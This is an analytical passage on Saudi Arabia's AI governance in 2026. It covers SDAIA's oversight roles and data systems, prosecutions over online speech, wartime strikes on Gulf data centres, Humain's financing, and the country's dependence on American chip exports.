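The March release cites the ethics centre in Riyadh and Saudi Arabia's membership of the Global Partnership on AI. Both give Saudi officials a part in international discussions, but neither makes an outside body responsible for supervising AI in the Kingdom.

Saudi Arabia joined the Global Partnership on AI in early 2026, before 2026 was designated the Year of AI, according to Middle East AI News. The partnership began in 2020 and merged its work with the OECD's in 2024. Members take part in policy discussions and expert projects, and support the OECD's AI principles, which include fairness, privacy, transparency, safety, accountability, and respect for human rights and democratic values. The principles are not legally binding, and no court or inspector enforces them. CMS notes that Saudi law does not formally incorporate them, although SDAIA's own principles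 are very similar.

The ethics centre is a UNESCO "category 2" centre, which works under UNESCO's auspices but is not legally part of the organisation. The host country normally pays for such a centre. According to Akhbaar24, the statute that the Cabinet approved on 4 August gives the centre legal personality and financial and administrative independence, and puts a board in charge of its plans, internal rules and finances. The centre is meant to support AI research and raise awareness of ethics.

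In practice, the centre seems close to SDAIA. After the vote, SDAIA's president said the agency was working closely with the centre on its development, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, the centre's acting director-general in September was Majed Al-Shehri, who appears to be the same person who was SDAIA's spokesperson in 2025. These ties do not prevent the centre from doing good research, but they make its formal independence less reassuring.

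The centre was most visible in 2026 for taking part in UNESCO's ethics forum in Riyadh. Published studies would be a better measure of its output, especially any that examined Saudi systems critically. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which Saudi Arabia adopted along with the other member states, states that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or social scoring. The centre could assess whether Saudi camera and data systems meet that standard.

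### The National Data Lake and state apps

The National Data Lake, the state's shared data store, grew from 320 connected systems in 2024 to more than 430 by March 2026. With shared data, an official could, for example, check the income and property of a family applying for housing support without asking for documents the state already has. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks among world’s top 10 for private AI investment* (2026) reports that the World Bank named the Kingdom a model for integrating government data.

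In 2024 the data lake held more than 100 terabytes from over 60 public bodies. That is about 3 megabytes per resident, enough for more than a thousand pages of plain text but only a few seconds of video, so the lake probably held mostly ordinary records rather than camera footage. SDAIA does not appear to have published a full list of the connected systems, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the data is about health, income, travel or policing.

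The data lake is separate from the Saudi Open Data Platform, where anyone can download government datasets. In June 2025, the platform had 11,439 datasets from 289 organisations. Publishing statistics there makes the government more transparent but does not show how officials use the personal records in the lake.

SDAIA also runs two apps that most residents are likely to need:

| App | Main purpose | Data involved |
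|---|---|---|
| Nafath | Login for government and some private services | Identity details, face checks and records of logins |
| Tawakkalna | Access to government services and digital documents | Identity, health, vehicle and other official records, depending on the service |

A central login is convenient and can reduce fraud, but it can also record which services a person uses and when. A system's purpose can also grow. SDAIA launched Tawakkalna in 2020 to manage movement permits during the pandemic and later turned it into a general app for government services. Many users presumably welcome the change, but people who accepted the app for a health emergency did not agree to everything the state later added.

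The published safeguards are mostly general. The data-protection law limits how public bodies use personal data, government policies classify data by sensitivity, and the cybersecurity authority sets security controls. These rules can reduce leaks and careless use, but they do less to stop an official who is authorized to see a record from viewing it for an improper reason.

As an additional safeguard, Estonia has an online tool that covers many official records and shows citizens which public bodies have looked at theirs. Citizens can complain if they see no good reason for the access. SDAIA could add something similar to Tawakkalna, and delay disclosure when records are viewed for an active criminal investigation. It could also publish how long the data lake keeps personal data, and commission independent audits of who uses it.

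### One agency with several roles

In December 2019, soon after SDAIA was founded, a Cabinet resolution cited by Gowling WLG made it responsible for both regulating and developing data and AI, as well as for oversight and coordination. In April 2026 SDAIA drafted a policy to restrict dangerous AI, and in June it drafted another to increase the use of AI in public bodies. The second policy aims to raise productivity and cut costs, according to Akhbaar24.

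This is arguably a conflict of interest, because SDAIA would have to investigate its own app if personal data leaked from Tawakkalna. A finding of serious negligence would embarrass the agency and might slow other projects it wanted to promote. Even honest staff might give a colleague's system the benefit of the doubt. European Union law tries to avoid this problem by requiring data-protection authorities to be completely independent.

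The official case for one agency is mainly that it improves coordination. The OECD's entry on AI offices lists inconsistent standards, duplicated spending and unmanaged risks among the problems that arise when departments work separately. Expertise is also scarce, and engineers who run large systems may understand their weaknesses better than lawyers in a separate office. SDAIA's president, Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, told reporters in September that the aim was for governance to keep up with innovation, not slow it, and to preserve the human role in decisions, according to Al-Eqtisadiah.

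These are good reasons for SDAIA to set common standards, but not for it to judge complaints about its own systems. The government could give that job to a separate body and leave SDAIA's other work unchanged. That body might still answer to the Crown Prince, which would limit its independence, but it would have less reason to protect SDAIA's projects. An easier first step would be for SDAIA to publish its data-protection decisions and the reasons for them, including any decisions against public bodies.

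### Surveillance, online speech and prosecutions

Saudi prosecutors can use several broad laws against online speech. The Anti-Cyber Crime Law of 2007 allows up to five years in prison for material that harms public order, religious values or public morals. The 2017 counter-terrorism law allows much longer sentences. Both can apply to AI-generated content, so someone who published a satirical deepfake of a minister could be prosecuted even though SDAIA's deepfake guidelines are only advice.

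#### Cases with no established role for AI

In 2022, a Saudi court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, to 34 years in prison over her activity on Twitter, which included support for detained women's rights activists. The UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention found her detention arbitrary. Courts later reduced the sentence, and she left prison in February 2025.

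Human Rights Watch documented the case of Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher whom a court sentenced to death in 2023 for posts on X and activity on YouTube. The public record does not show how the authorities found his two X accounts, which had ten followers in total. Software could have searched for critical posts, or an informant could have reported him, so his case is not evidence of AI surveillance.

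Other documented surveillance used people or ordinary spyware. In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. US prosecutors also charged another former employee, who had looked up thousands of accounts. In 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that Pegasus spyware had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada, and linked the operation to Saudi Arabia. Pegasus can copy messages and switch on a microphone without AI.

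The Interior Ministry's Absher app, a simple digital service, made an existing legal restriction on women's rights easier to enforce. In 2019 Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International criticised a feature that let men control whether women under their guardianship could travel abroad. Later that year the government changed the law to let women aged 21 and over obtain passports and travel without a guardian's permission.

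#### Where AI is involved

The clearest public example of AI surveillance is SDAIA's Baseer platform, which analyses camera images to help manage crowds of pilgrims in Mecca. The safety case is strong, since a crush during the 2015 pilgrimage killed hundreds of people by the official count and more than 2,000 by the Associated Press's. However, similar camera networks could help the police track individuals. Rules on who can search the images, and for how long, would make it easier to tell crowd safety from general surveillance.

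Rights groups have also worried about where companies store data. In 2021 Human Rights Watch, Access Now and dozens of other organisations and individuals asked Google to halt its plan for a cloud region in Saudi Arabia, because the authorities might gain access to users' data. Google said it had commissioned an independent human-rights assessment, and the region opened in 2023. The groups were warning of a risk and did not claim to have found misuse at the site. The same concern applies to the data centres now under construction, which will hold far more data.

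No prosecution has been confirmed to have involved AI, but this is only weak evidence that the authorities do not use AI to find critics. Saudi security trials are often closed, and prosecutors have little reason to reveal how an investigation began. AI makes it much easier to read millions of posts, so a government that already punishes online criticism could find many more people to prosecute. That danger comes mostly from the speech laws, so better data protection alone would not remove it.

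#### The government's reply

Saudi officials reject much of this criticism. In 2021 an official source told the state news agency that claims about the use of spyware to monitor communications were untrue. In 2024 the government confirmed to UN experts that a court had sentenced Manahel al-Otaibi, a fitness instructor, to 11 years in prison. It said she had committed terrorist offences unrelated to her social-media posts. Amnesty International and ALQST, a Saudi rights group, said the charges concerned her clothing and her posts supporting women's rights.

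The Crown Prince told Fox News in September 2023 that he was ashamed of the death sentence Mohammed al-Ghamdi had received for his online activity. He said that he could not tell a judge to ignore the law, but that the government was working to change bad laws. An appeal court overturned the death sentence in 2024, and al-Ghamdi then received 30 years in prison for the same activity.

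## Analysts on the war, public finances and dependence on the United States

Foreign technology companies kept announcing AI projects in Saudi Arabia through nine months of regional war. But the largest sums Humain appears to have secured since the summer came from state-controlled bodies: $2.6 billion in cash from Aramco and up to $667 million in loans from an infrastructure fund. The analysts who argued that the Gulf would keep its advantages wrote before missiles began damaging office towers in Riyadh, and some of their reasons have since weakened.

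### The war and the data centres

The war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli attacks on Iran, ten days before the Cabinet named 2026 the Year of AI. Iran retaliated against all six Gulf monarchies within hours (Alexander 2026, *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*). On the second day a drone hit an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in Dubai, the first military attack on a large commercial cloud provider. Alexander describes one direct hit, with nearby strikes disrupting a second site in Dubai and one in Bahrain, whereas Hancock (2026), in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*, counts two direct hits in the Emirates and a near miss in Bahrain.

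AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which have separate power supplies so that a failure in one does not stop the others. The strikes impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, and banks, payment platforms and consumer services suffered outages. Most customers recovered by restoring backups or moving data to other regions. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). AWS's Bahrain region was still effectively offline. AWS says it is replacing the damaged infrastructure.

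Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. Iranian media threatened sites belonging to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Several of these companies are partners of Humain, so the partnerships that supply Saudi Arabia with chips may also make its data centres more likely targets.

The United States and Iran announced a deal in June. Nakhoul's *Analysis-Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war* (2026) reported from interviews with Gulf sources, diplomats and analysts that the war had badly shaken Gulf confidence in American protection. The deal soon collapsed, and mediation had stalled by early December, according to Arab News' *Leaders at Doha Forum voice frustration* (2026).

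A separate truce in Yemen broke down in July. The Iran-backed Houthi movement later declared a naval blockade of Saudi Arabia, began hitting Saudi ships, territory and oil facilities, and then seized Yemen's entire Red Sea coast, according to The Straits Times' *Riyadh financial district targeted, Aramco tower damaged* (2026). The main attacks since September include:

- 8 September: strikes wounded 73 people and halted work at some energy facilities (CNA's *Houthi attacks disrupt Saudi energy facilities, wound 73, authorities say* (2026)).
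- October: the Houthis hit Riyadh's airport in back-to-back strikes (Nashrulla, *Saudi minister says kingdom is fearless after deadly Houthi strikes*, 2026).
- 8 November: shrapnel damaged an Aramco tower in Riyadh's financial district.
- 19 November: witnesses reported damage to the skyscraper that houses PIF's headquarters (CNA's *Riyadh skyscraper damaged as Saudi Arabia reports new Houthi attacks* (2026)).
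- 3 December: debris from an intercepted missile tore a hole in an office tower in central Riyadh and wounded four people (Al-Monitor's *Attack hits centre of Saudi capital for first time in Houthi war* (2026)).
- 6 December: a projectile hit Al Faisaliah Tower, and the Houthis claimed the attack (Nandkeolyar, Pavithran and colleagues, *Middle East War*, 2026).

It is unclear whether any attack has hit a Saudi data centre. *Fierce revenge* (2026), on the Greek financial news site bankingnews.gr, includes Google sites among the Houthis' targets, but neither Google nor the Saudi government appears to have confirmed this. The lack of other reports is weak evidence that the sites are intact, because the interior ministry has repeatedly warned residents not to publish images of impacts. An operator could also keep quiet about damage to a half-built site more easily than about a long outage at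 a public cloud, which customers would notice.

### Reasons for investors to stay away

Some analysts were pessimistic within weeks. *Trump helped build the Middle East’s AI ambitions*, a CNN report by Liu and Eadicicco from March, quotes Paul Meeks of the investment bank Freedom Capital Markets as saying that a war of "a couple months" would mean reassessing "just about everything". Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities expected technology companies to delay some plans and cut others if the war dragged on. Both men work for firms that serve investors, so they were mainly judging what the companies would do rather than whether Gulf governments would keep building. Ginger Matchett of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, pointed out that operators had prepared mostly for cyberattacks, not drones.

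Investors who stay will want more protection. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, May 2026) describes two ways to provide it. Governments could place air defences around each large data centre or rely on the national systems that protect cities and power stations. Soliman thinks national coverage could cost more and leave gaps. He also recommends spreading capacity over several sites, with spare power and cooling at each.

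He considers such defence feasible because only about 5% of the missiles and drones that Iran had launched by 6 May reached their targets or otherwise caused an impact. By his figures, 150 of 2,201 ballistic missiles got through, as did 253 of 5,208 drones. Those are good results for a country as a whole but less comforting for the owner of one building. If an attacker sent 20 drones at a single campus and each had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one hit would be:

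1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A successful interception can also cause damage, as it did when debris fell in Riyadh. Data centres are easy to disable because they depend on delicate equipment, cooling and outside power. A drone that missed the computers could still stop them by hitting a substation.

Elizabeth Dent, a former director for the Gulf at the Pentagon, agrees that costs have risen. In *Saudi AI Ambitions Create a U.S. Opening* (2026), she says that firms are paying for higher insurance premiums, better cybersecurity and stronger buildings, and that customers will eventually bear these costs. Her source for this claim is a market report on the defence industry, which is poor evidence of what insurers charge a data centre. Insurers' quotes for Saudi sites before and after July would be much more useful.

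Foreign staff may be harder to attract too. Alexander reports that technology recruiters saw a sharp fall in job advertisements and applications after the war began, although he considers it too early to measure the effect. Riyadh's schools later spent weeks teaching remotely because of the attacks, which would matter to an engineer deciding whether to bring a family. The favourable figures on AI professionals moving to the Kingdom are from 2025, so they do not reflect these changes.

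### Reasons to expect the Gulf to keep its advantages

Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, argues that the war has changed none of the Gulf's three main advantages: capital, energy and geography. His article relies partly on conversations with people in the industry and with Gulf officials, who have an obvious reason to say their plans are on track. Soliman also works on AI and computing infrastructure at McLarty Associates, a Washington advisory firm, so he may have a professional interest in such projects going ahead.

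Alexander, a fellow at Rice University's Baker Institute in Texas, reaches a similar conclusion, mostly from published documents and his own budget forecasts. He had finished an optimistic draft in late February and added a section on the war afterwards. The institute released the expanded draft in April as a working paper, without editorial review. Alexander sets out the conditions under which his original conclusion would fail, though an author in his position could easily be too reluctant to abandon it.

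The argument about capital is that sovereign funds can wait decades for a return and so will not panic over a drone strike. Alexander adds that the funds' reserves are far larger than any likely loss of revenue from the war. But Soliman goes too far in claiming that no other class of investor is spending $30–50 billion on a single gigawatt. By Alexander's figures, four American companies planned to spend $650 billion between them in 2026, enough for 13 to 22 GW at Soliman's cost per gigawatt. These companies can build in many countries, so Gulf governments still have to persuade them to build in the Gulf.

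Soliman also cites South Korea, Taiwan and Ukraine, which all built strategic industries while under threat. The comparison with Ukraine is weak because the war created demand for Ukrainian drones and other weapons, while missile attacks do not create demand for computing in Riyadh. Taiwan is a better example, but its chipmakers have skills that customers cannot easily find elsewhere, whereas a customer of a Saudi data centre can run the same AI model in Finland or Texas.

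The energy argument was stronger in May than it is now. Soliman warned that attacks on Gulf power plants would be a different order of risk, which had not yet occurred. The September strikes halted energy facilities in Saudi Arabia, though it is unclear from the reports whether they reduced the electricity supply. Cheap power is also of little use if an attack stops the chips from running.

Soliman estimates that a signal takes 25–40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to users in South Asia and back, compared with 150–200 from the eastern United States. The difference of about an eighth of a second is an advantage for services that must respond instantly, such as voice assistants, but hardly matters for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer. An Indian company could also use a data centre in Mumbai, which would be faster than one in the Gulf or the United States.

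Alexander thought that Saudi Arabia might benefit relative to its neighbours, since it had suffered fewer Iranian attacks and had room to build on the Red Sea, far from Iran. He judged Oxagon, where Humain and DataVolt are building, the best place to avoid attacks from either Iran or Yemen. His assessment is less reassuring now that the Houthis have made gains on the Red Sea coast. Their missiles have previously reached Eilat in southern Israel, which is farther from Yemen, so distance alone will not protect Oxagon. It may still be safer than Riyadh.

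Both sides agreed that much depended on how long the war lasted and how it ended. Marc Einstein of Counterpoint Research, one of the more hopeful analysts in the CNN report, thought the Gulf's future in AI was still bright but that timelines might slip. Alexander's worst cases included a peace in which the United States or Israel periodically bombed Iran again, which would keep the Gulf under constant threat. The collapse of the June deal left the region closer to that outcome than to the lasting settlement he thought would quickly restore confidence.

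### Decisions since the strikes

Alexander found no cancelled AI projects in the Gulf, but he was writing only weeks into the war, and companies usually delay a project before they cancel it. In May, Soliman noted that the investment company Brookfield had confirmed it would go ahead with its $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign fund. This is good evidence that investors are not leaving the Gulf en masse, but it concerns Qatar rather than Saudi Arabia and came before the fighting in Yemen resumed.

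The LEAP fair then brought several American partnerships. Besides the data-centre projects, Dent lists an agreement to put Humain's ALLaM model into Microsoft products and another to run self-driving lorries with the American company Applied Intuition. According to Hancock, Humain told Bloomberg in September that the war had not changed its timetable. The partnerships show that American companies still wanted to do business in Saudi Arabia. They are weaker evidence that these companies would risk money there, because a chipmaker or software company can earn revenue from a project that somebody else pays for.

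AWS is the most useful test, since Iran attacked it directly and it spends its own money on data centres. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, told CNN in March that he was as "bullish" as ever about the Middle East in the long term. AWS went ahead with its older plan for a Saudi cloud region but sharply reduced its near-term plans for an AI Zone with Humain. It has not publicly blamed the war, and chip supply or weak demand could also explain the change. Still, a company that had become more cautious would be expected to finish an old project and shrink a new one.

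American interest continued after the October attacks on Riyadh's airport. Ten days after Nashrulla's report on the attacks, The National reported Humain's latest Nvidia expansion, which is partly for an American customer, although the agreements were not yet final. In November, PIF and Aramco gave Humain's 2030 goal as 3 GW, up from the 1.9 GW Humain had cited in September. They did not explain the increase and may have adopted the national goal, which is also 3 GW.

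On this evidence, the prediction that foreign companies would abandon the Gulf was wrong, at least for the first nine months. The prediction that they would let others carry more of the risk looks more accurate. Al-Monitor's *Houthi attacks undermine Saudi Arabia's economic ambitions* (2026) reported in October that closed airports and a near-standstill in the capital had disrupted plans to attract foreign investment in general. Late in November, The Irish Times' *How Saudi Arabia’s dreams came under attack* (2026) reported that the strikes had shaken the Crown Prince's plans. AI companies are probably affected too, but any changes in their decisions may take several months to appear in construction figures.

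### Who will pay for Humain

The government's finances were under strain before the war. Alexander cites an expected budget deficit of about 6% of GDP for 2026. He thought the war might add little to it, because Saudi Arabia could bypass the Strait of Hormuz and higher oil prices could make up for some lost exports. The bypass is a pipeline to the Red Sea, where the Houthis have since declared their blockade. Tankers can still leave northwards through Egypt, but strikes on tankers, refineries and storage sites make his forecast look too optimistic. The government will also have to spend more on air defence.

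PIF still wants to invest in AI. Its governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, told a conference in Miami in March that data centres remained a priority. But PIF now expects the state to provide less of the money. Its 2026–2030 strategy aims to expand opportunities for the private sector and make national companies competitive abroad, according to the press release that Abdel Azim reproduces. Kurt Davis Jr, who runs regional debt and capital advice at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that PIF has said its companies must take less money from the state.

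The official account sounds more confident. A week after the September attacks on energy sites, the Saudi Press Agency wrote of a digital sector that attracts "significant domestic and international capital", in Arab News' *PIF accelerates Saudi Arabia’s global AI leadership through strategic investments and infrastructure* (2026). For Humain, the sources of money look like this:

| Source | Amount | Status | Who provides the money |
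|---|---|---|---|
| Aramco's 49% stake | $2.6 billion in cash in 2026 | Deal closed | State-controlled oil company |
| National Infrastructure Fund | Up to $667 million | Loans signed | State lender |
| Data-centre fund | $2.5 billion at first | Planned | Global and local investors |
| Share listing | Not published | Planned by 2029 | Public investors |

Aramco gives Humain a large customer as well as cash. It already uses AI for tasks such as mapping reservoirs and predicting equipment failures, and it plans to run more of this work on Humain's computers. It estimates that AI added $1.8 billion of value in 2024. A reliable domestic customer is especially useful when foreign ones are nervous. But the deal only moves part of the cost from one state-controlled body to another, so it does little to reduce the state's overall exposure.

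The infrastructure loans are also public money. They are the first under a January framework that allowed up to $1.2 billion to develop 250 MW, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). A technology blog, Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), reports that about $293 million is for chips, covering only 25 MW, and $373 million is for substations and power lines that could serve up to 1 GW. It dates the signing to 8 November, the day of the attack on the Aramco tower. Building the grid first is sensible if connections are the main bottleneck, but if customers do not come, the state will have paid for power lines that are little used.

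The planned $2.5 billion fund would bring in outside money. It would help pay for 250 MW of data centres that Humain is building with Al Moammar Information Systems, according to unnamed people familiar with the plan cited in Al-Eqtisadiah's *هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات* (2026). They say the capacity could eventually reach 1 GW. Humain does not appear to have announced any investors yet.

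Most of the cost would probably come from lenders. Alvarez & Marsal estimates that the country's AI and cloud expansion needs up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt, if developers deliver about half of the capacity they have announced. In that estimate, every dollar from investors supports a little over four dollars of spending. If the same ratio applied to the new fund:

1. $2.5 billion × 4.2 = $10.5 billion of total spending.
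2. $10.5 billion ÷ 0.25 GW = $42 billion per gigawatt.

This is within Soliman's range of $30–50 billion, so the plan is plausible in theory. But lenders normally want long contracts with reliable customers before they finance a data centre, and Hancock points out that the war could make such customers harder to find.

Alvarez & Marsal is more optimistic about demand. It calculates that Saudi Arabia has 12 watts of data-centre capacity per person, compared with about 50 in the Emirates and the United States, and calls this "a build-out waiting to be financed". The firm sells advice on raising finance, so it benefits if investors agree. The comparison with the Emirates also makes the case for building look stronger than it is. The Emirates has about a third as many people as Saudi Arabia and serves customers across the region, so its capacity per person is a poor guide to what Saudi residents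 need.

Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, aims to list the company in Riyadh and New York by 2029. Listing would require audited accounts, which would make Humain's claims about customers and revenue easier to check. Davis warns that public investors would be buying shares during construction, with most of the spending still to come.

### The fund that buys customers

Humain also plans a venture fund of at least $10 billion, which Amin said could launch by the end of 2026. The fund will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the Kingdom. Soliman describes this as industrial policy in the form of a venture fund.

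Suppose Humain buys $100 million of shares in an American start-up, which agrees to spend $40 million renting Humain's computers. Humain gets the shares and $40 million in revenue, so its net outlay is $60 million plus the cost of running the machines. The deal could be good for Humain if those machines would otherwise have stood idle. But if another customer would have paid for them, Humain has gained much less than the $40 million in sales.

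| Party | Possible gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Capital and access to scarce chips | Higher prices or interruptions than with another provider |
| Humain | Shares, revenue and a well-known customer | Losing the investment and the customer together |
| Outside investors in the fund | Part of the start-up's growth | A weaker choice of companies, because of the conditions |
| PIF and Aramco | Fuller data centres and new jobs | Paying for empty buildings if the start-ups fail |

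The third line could create risks for outside investors. Successful start-ups with several offers could refuse Humain's conditions and raise money elsewhere, leaving the fund with companies that had fewer options. Humain would also earn the computing revenue, while the fund's other investors would share only in the value of the start-ups. Those investors could reasonably ask for lower fees or a veto over the computing contracts. The conditions would deter fewer start-ups when chips are scarce, because many would want the computing power anyway.

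The war links these risks because a strike on a Saudi data centre could interrupt the start-up's service, cut Humain's revenue and lower the value of its shares at the same time. The start-up could reduce its exposure by keeping backups in another country, which the fund seems to allow, since it requires only "part" of the start-up's computing to be in the Kingdom. This would be harder for a company handling Saudi personal data, because the law sets conditions on sending it abroad.

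Circular deals like this are common in the AI industry, and Humain's investment in Luma AI already follows the pattern. They are not necessarily wasteful, since a customer's early purchases can help a new supplier grow. But anyone valuing Humain for its stock-market listing will need to know how much of its revenue comes from companies it funded.

### American leverage

Saudi Arabia can own the land, buildings and power supply of a data centre, but it needs American permission to install the best chips. Washington has approved a limited number for Humain, with security conditions. The Emirates has since obtained better terms. A new export status lets G42, its leading AI company, buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027, provided it does not change its structure.

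Keeping access to the American AI industry may be another reason for Humain to look for outside investors. Soliman told Hancock that G42 and Humain both want to stay within that industry, and that American shareholders, possibly even majority owners, could help them do so. G42 has held early talks about selling a majority stake to US companies. By contrast, Humain's long-planned sale to Aramco in November left Saudi state-controlled bodies with all of the company. A New York listing could add American shareholders later, but giving them control would conflict with the aim of building a national AI company.

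Dent wants the United States to use its position to offer Saudi Arabia more chips in stages. Her proposal has these main parts:

- Monitor where the chips are and how customers use them.
- Require strong cybersecurity and enforceable limits on Chinese access.
- Negotiate AI together with arms sales, missile defence, civil nuclear power and other issues.
- Encourage Saudi Arabia and the Emirates to adopt common technical and security standards.

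She published her brief for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy on 4 September, before the worst attacks on Riyadh. It draws mainly on public announcements and is openly about what would serve American interests. If the chips were sold in stages, Washington could stop further sales if Saudi Arabia broke its promises, instead of having to recover chips already delivered. But Humain would have to raise money and sign customers without knowing whether the next shipment would arrive.

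Linking AI to every other dispute would increase this uncertainty. A disagreement over nuclear power could delay a data centre that had met all its security conditions, and investors could not assess that risk in advance. Washington could keep most of the leverage Dent wants by publishing clear technical conditions for each stage and promising to approve sales once Humain met them.

Saudi Arabia is responding to its dependence on the United States by making itself hard to replace. Dent describes a strategy of keeping the infrastructure, applications, data and regional customers while buying from many foreign suppliers. If Microsoft sells products that use ALLaM and American AI companies depend on Saudi data centres, a sudden export ban would hurt them too, giving them reason to lobby against it. Demand for computing also strengthens the Saudi position. Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner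 company, told Haranas that people underestimate how scarce computing capacity is, so an American tenant might struggle to find as much elsewhere.

For now, Saudi Arabia depends on the United States much more than the reverse. Humain's confirmed Nvidia cluster is tiny by American standards, and its customers could move if they had to, as most AWS customers did after the March strikes. Chips age quickly, so Humain will keep needing new ones even after it finishes its buildings. Saudi Arabia could gain real influence by supplying several gigawatts that American companies could not replace, but it would need American chips to do so.

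Chinese suppliers offer a partial alternative to American ones. In the same week as the American deals at LEAP, Saudi companies announced cloud projects with BytePlus and Tencent, and a laptop deal with Lenovo. Dent also mentions an Arabic model built on a Chinese platform, which she attributes to "other Saudi companies", though the headline in her link names Humain. Running a Chinese model in Riyadh does not give China access to American chips, so it would not necessarily break a rule against leaking technology to China. Using Chinese models would matter more if Washington adopted Dent's broader aim of discouraging Chinese models and standards.

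The war gives Washington more leverage but also reasons to be generous. Alexander notes that Gulf governments had strongly advised against attacking Iran and then suffered much of the retaliation, and he thinks the United States may ease chip exports to repair relations. Saudi Arabia has meanwhile sought more help with its defence. It signed a pact with Qatar in early December, according to *Middle East conflict* (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026), and Turkey has supported its air defences. A substitute for Nvidia will be harder to find than additional defence partners.
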